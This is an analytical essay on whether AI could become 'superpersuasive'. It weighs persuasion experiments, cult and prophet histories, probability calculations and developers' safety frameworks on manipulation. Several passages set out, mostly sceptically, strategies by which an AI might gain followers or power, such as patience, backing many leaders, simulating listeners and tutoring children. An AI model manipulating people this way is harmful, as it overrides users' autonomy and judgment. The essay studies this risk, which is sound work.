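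In short conversations about government policy, AI can be more persuasive than the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far each of 275 human persuaders moved opinion by text. The best of them moved it 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI. People within the same group, such as the debaters, typically differed from their group's average by less than a point. Founding a cult is a very different task, and nobody has tested an AI at it.

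### Leaders and their circumstances

If individual skill varies so little, famous leaders may owe much of their success to circumstances. Carl Jung thought Hitler voiced what many Germans already unconsciously felt. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Sabbatai Zevi claimed to be the Messiah for 17 years before the claim won wide support. An AI with the gifts of any of these men might usually fail to win followers, because most audiences aren't waiting for such a person.

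*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted online, argues that an AI could get around the need for lucky circumstances by being patient. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI could wait too, or support many would-be leaders and concentrate on those who made progress. The essay also points out that openly wanting power is rare in general but common among dictators, so their rise can't have been pure luck.

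The argument from ambition is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose 100,000 of a billion adults crave power, and 100 of them become dictators. All 100 needed their ambition, but the other 99,900 were ambitious too and failed. Some of the 100 may have been more skilful than those who failed and some luckier, and we can't tell which from a list of dictators.

Trying many times would help more. In the rough calculation about prophets, ten in 28,000 new religions produced devotion as extreme as that at Jonestown. At that rate, someone would have to found about 1,900 religions to have an even chance of one such case. An AI might do this more easily than a person could, but people would probably notice, because the whole world produces only about that many new religions in two or three years.

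The essay also predicts that AI will create the kind of crisis in which such leaders thrive, for example by putting many people out of work. That could happen, but a crisis creates openings for every persuader, including those who oppose each other.

### Unlimited time, knowledge and search

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it absurd to suppose that humans are close to the limit of persuasion. He imagines an AI that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, but also reads every signal in the conversation correctly, knows far more than they do, never makes an emotional mistake, and can think for as long as necessary before replying. It could also try out replies on simulated people before choosing one, much as some game-playing programs play out many possible continuations to see which moves tend to end well.

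Choosing among a dozen draft replies made a small model much more persuasive. That model planned only one reply ahead, so planning further ahead might help more.

The gain from planning depends on how accurate the simulated person is. A chess program knows exactly what a move does to the board, but nobody knows exactly what a sentence will do to a listener. If a simulation correctly predicts the gist of each answer 80% of the time, the chance that it predicts ten in a row is

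0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The AI could adjust after every real answer, so it wouldn't need to get all ten right. But a plan that relied on the tenth answer would usually fail.

In the 2025 experiments, more information about the listener also did surprisingly little to make the models more persuasive. An AI that had talked with someone every day for years would have far more information than those models had, and it might use it better.

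Learning what produces devotion is also difficult. A developer can collect opinion ratings right after thousands of conversations and train a model to raise them, but devotion takes months or years to develop, so there would be far less feedback to learn from. A model trained on immediate ratings might become very good at producing changes that fade, as most of the AI's effect on policy opinions did within ten months.

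An AI might also achieve superpersuasion without any new skill. Each great persuader convinces only some people, so an AI that could imitate whichever persuader suited the listener could convince more people than any one of them. Suppose ten leaders can each convert 3% of a population. If nobody would follow more than one of them, the AI could convert 30%, but if all ten appeal to the same people, it could still convert only 3%.

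Nobody has measured how much such audiences overlap. The studies of recruits suggest substantial overlap, because people with weak outside ties who were looking for a cause turn up in several quite different groups. But Sabbatai Zevi and Nongqawuse promised what their communities already hoped for, and so reached people who would never have joined a fringe sect. I would be surprised if the overlap were either almost complete or almost zero.

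### What a text channel leaves out

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could write ten words that would make him kill himself. Greater intelligence doesn't always make up for having less to work with. A chess program that can beat the world champion would lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces.

Human recruiters offered much more than words. Guests at Boonville got meals, affection and a break from making decisions, and people who joined the Unification Church got friends, work and eventually a spouse. By default, a chatbot has no money or status to give. Users who tire of it can close the window, whereas Bo and Peep's recruits had often given away the homes they might have returned to.

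Some of these limits are already weakening. AI can produce speech, images and video as well as text, and some users treat chatbots as friends or partners. People who admire the same AI could befriend each other and provide the company it can't, although the groups that formed around AI personas in 2025 don't seem to have recruited many outsiders.

An AI could also earn trust by being useful, which seems to me the most plausible route to unusual influence. Someone an AI has advised well for years about their health and taxes has a sensible reason to listen when it tells them something they can't check. Few prophets had such a record, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* jokes that people would be much easier to convert to a god who actually answers prayers.

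The essay also notes that religions have always found children easier to teach than adults. Nazi schooling still had detectable effects half a century later, and an AI tutor could spend more time with a child than any missionary spends with a convert. But the Nazis silenced nearly everyone who disagreed with them, so an AI tutor might have much less effect on children who could also hear from other adults.

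Some people count bribery, blackmail and drugs as "superpersuasion". This makes it much easier to believe that superpersuasion is possible, since all three already work on humans. But an official who takes a bribe hasn't come to believe anything, so such cases are not evidence about conversion.

### Levels of superpersuasion

One scale that circulates in online discussions separates five levels of ability. The right-hand column compares them with the evidence.

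| Level | What the AI could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade people less well than a friend or a decent salesman | AI has passed this level in text conversations with strangers |
| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a friend who wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealer | AI beats debaters and canvassers by text, but nobody has compared it with friends |
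| Charismatic leader | Win people to a cause to which they devote their lives | A few humans have done it with some audiences |
| Hypnotic | Do this to a great many people with a personal appeal to each, or get someone to do things they would never normally do | No clear human example |
| Total control | Make anyone do anything | None |

In theory, the right words or sounds might get a person to do anything they are physically able to do. Some state of the brain would presumably lead to each action, and the words or sounds might produce that state. Researchers can do something similar to AI models by using a model's internal workings to find a harmless-looking input that triggers a particular output. But nobody has comparable knowledge of a living brain, which may also be too unpredictable to steer this way. Hypnotists come closest, but they need willing subjects and generally can't get them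 to harm themselves.

People who disagree about superpersuasion are often discussing different levels of the scale. Caplan rejects total control, while Mowshowitz defends something closer to the third or fourth level, so both could be right.

How strongly a persuader influences each person should be considered separately from how many people it reaches. An AI might talk with a billion people and still have no more influence over each of them than a good salesman does. Whether that limit would matter depends on whether the AI needs to persuade many people or particular ones.

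### Many people or a few chosen ones

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of convincing any one person, and that each attempt is independent, which means that the result with one person doesn't affect the chances with another. If it talks to 20 people, the chance that it convinces at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If it has to convince five particular people, the chance that it succeeds with all of them is

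0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about once in three million tries. The next table shows how the results change as the AI becomes more persuasive.

| Chance of convincing each person | Converts among a million people | At least one of 20 | All of five named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 64% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 7% | 70,000 | 77% | 1 in 595,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | Nearly certain | 1 in 32 |
| 87% | 870,000 | Nearly certain | 1 in 2 |

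A small improvement in the conversion rate, from 5% to 7%, would bring 20,000 more converts in a population of a million, but it would make almost no practical difference to someone who needed to convert five particular people. To have an even chance of converting all five, the AI would have to convert 87% of the people it talked to, far more than any prophet or missionary in this record managed with strangers.

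Most of the famous human successes came from persuading whoever was receptive, which is easier than persuading a particular person. Jim Jones needed about a thousand people to follow him to Guyana, but nearly any thousand would do. A cult leader can therefore fail to persuade almost everyone and still look irresistible to those who see only the followers.

Repeating the attempt may not help much with a particular person. If each conversation had a separate 5% chance of success, 14 conversations would give about even odds of convincing someone. But if the AI always convinces 5% of people and never convinces the others, a hundred conversations with a randomly chosen person would still succeed only 5% of the time. The Italian study, in which people with strong convictions mostly kept them through four weekly conversations, fits the second case somewhat better, although four conversations are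 too few to settle the question.

### When one system speaks to everyone

Those calculations fail if the attempts aren't independent, and with AI they may not be. Human missionaries differ in talent and make different mistakes, while copies of one model have the same strengths and blind spots. If the model finds an argument that works, every copy can use it at once, and an argument with an obvious flaw will fail everywhere.

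In an extreme case, there might be a 5% chance that the AI has found an argument that convinces everyone, and a 95% chance that it has found nothing that convinces anyone. Each person's chance of being convinced is still 5%. But the chance of convincing all five named people rises from one in 3.2 million to 5%, and the chance of convincing at least one of 20 falls from 64% to 5%.

In a milder, more realistic case, the AI has a 10% chance of finding an argument with a 50% chance of convincing each listener, and otherwise it convinces nobody. The average success rate is again 5%, but the AI would convince all five people about once in 320 tries. Even a moderate correlation between listeners' responses makes convincing all five far more likely than in the simple calculation.

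Listeners also influence each other. Someone who hears the same claim from four friends may take this as four separate pieces of evidence, even if all four got it from the same chatbot. But one person who spots the trick can also warn the others.

The companies that build the models could have the same kind of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. If rival campaigns all used the same few models, those decisions could favor the same side in every contest, even if the campaigns had equal access to the models.

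### Whether a slight advantage is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI might gain great power without anything like hypnosis if it were only a little more persuasive than the best humans but could work everywhere at once. The essay cites people with "AI psychosis" as proof that existing models can manipulate some users into ruining their lives.

Those cases are weak evidence for the claim because the users generally raised their own subjects. To build a movement, an AI would have to lead many people to the same belief, which missionaries find hard.

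The latest results on policy opinions allow a rough estimate of what AI persuasion could achieve at scale. Five to ten months after a conversation, the AI's average effect was 1.9 points. To move average opinion by one lasting point, a campaign would therefore need to reach about 5.3 million of a country's 10 million voters. At 14 minutes each, the conversations would take more than 1.2 million hours. Human canvassers working 2,000 hours a year would need about 600 person-years, while an AI could hold all the conversations in one evening.

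5.3 million people would still have to agree to a 14-minute conversation about politics. AI removes the shortage of persuaders but not of willing listeners. Jehovah's Witnesses preached for almost 1.8 billion hours in one year without converting most of the world.

Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more than skill for mass influence. A large audience reduces the need for a brilliant persuader, who may achieve little without one. Developers of popular chatbots are unusual because they already have both a large audience and a brilliant persuader.

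The essay also describes an objection from its author's friend that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that many people are always competing for influence, so nobody keeps an easy advantage for long. Society also reacts to new methods, unlike a computer system. If every campaign gets the same persuasive AI, their efforts should partly cancel out, and cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with rich ones.

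Competition protects people, but incompletely. It works best when people hear both sides, as they do in an election, but nobody argues the other side in a private conversation with a chatbot. It also gives the best-funded side an advantage if better models cost more. And it doesn't reliably favour the truth, since inaccurate claims seem to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. The essay replies that competition has failed before, citing how common revolutions are and the dictators who have kept power for life. These examples show that competition can fail, but not how often.

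People could also learn to distrust AI, but there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Websites might instead restrict AI's access by checking that their users are human.

### Altman's forecast and later ones

The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes a post from 25 October 2023 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed ours. He thought this might lead to strange outcomes.

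Altman looks partly right so far. AI is now more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations about policy, and it is not yet better than people at everything. But its advantage over the debaters depended on sending long messages quickly, and most of the effect soon wore off. The amount it can write in 14 minutes is superhuman, but there is no evidence that it can win the kind of devotion Altman's readers may have imagined.

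A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* made nearly the opposite guess, that AI would surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion. The commenter reasoned that people who could persuade others presumably had more surviving children, so humans evolved to be good at it, while a talent for algebra made little difference. Feedback on persuasion is also slower than feedback on mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs in minutes. The commenter admitted that the success of existing models at written argument counts against this guess.

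Others think persuasive ability has hardly improved since GPT-4o, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories much more than GPT-4o did in similar experiments, but Google found no significant improvement in manipulation when it tested Gemini 3 Pro against its earlier models.

There seems to be no public forecast that gives a date and a probability for superpersuasion, perhaps because nobody has agreed what would count. A useful forecast would have to specify the belief, the audience, the time allowed and how long the belief must last. For example, it might give the probability that, by a certain date, an AI given a month with randomly chosen adults could convince a tenth of them of something they had considered almost impossible, with half of those still believing it a year later. Researchers couldn't ethically run that test with a harmful falsehood, so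 the first clear evidence may come from events outside the laboratory.

### How developers rate the risk

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and rated it from low to critical. A critical rating meant roughly that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to total control on the five-level scale.

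In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would manage the risk through rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks the company planned to research.

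OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists the risk again, now as "harmful manipulation", among four systemic risks. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate the public. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no severity levels for manipulation, although it sets three for each of the other risks. The company thinks monitoring a model after release is often a better safeguard than testing it beforehand.

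OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This definition suits a cyberattack better than a slow change in what millions of people believe, which might never produce one identifiable incident.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company recommends protecting such a model against theft about as strictly as one that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but less strictly than one that could automate AI research. It argues that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society could defend itself, so stronger security wouldn't be worth the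 harm to innovation.

The human record gives this reasoning some support. Mass conversion has usually taken generations, and most measured changes of opinion fade. But people can only defend themselves against persuasion they notice, and thousands of private conversations are much harder to notice than a speech in a stadium.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the model was better at manipulation than methods that don't use generative AI, but had not reached Google's threshold, or even the lower level that triggers a closer look. This is consistent with the experiment in which the same model raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points, because a model can change many people's minds without causing harm on the scale Google has in mind. Google DeepMind (2026) says it will keep refining its tests as models improve. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System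 Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

Monitoring after release works only for models that the developer runs itself. Once someone has downloaded a freely available model, its developer can't see what they use it for.
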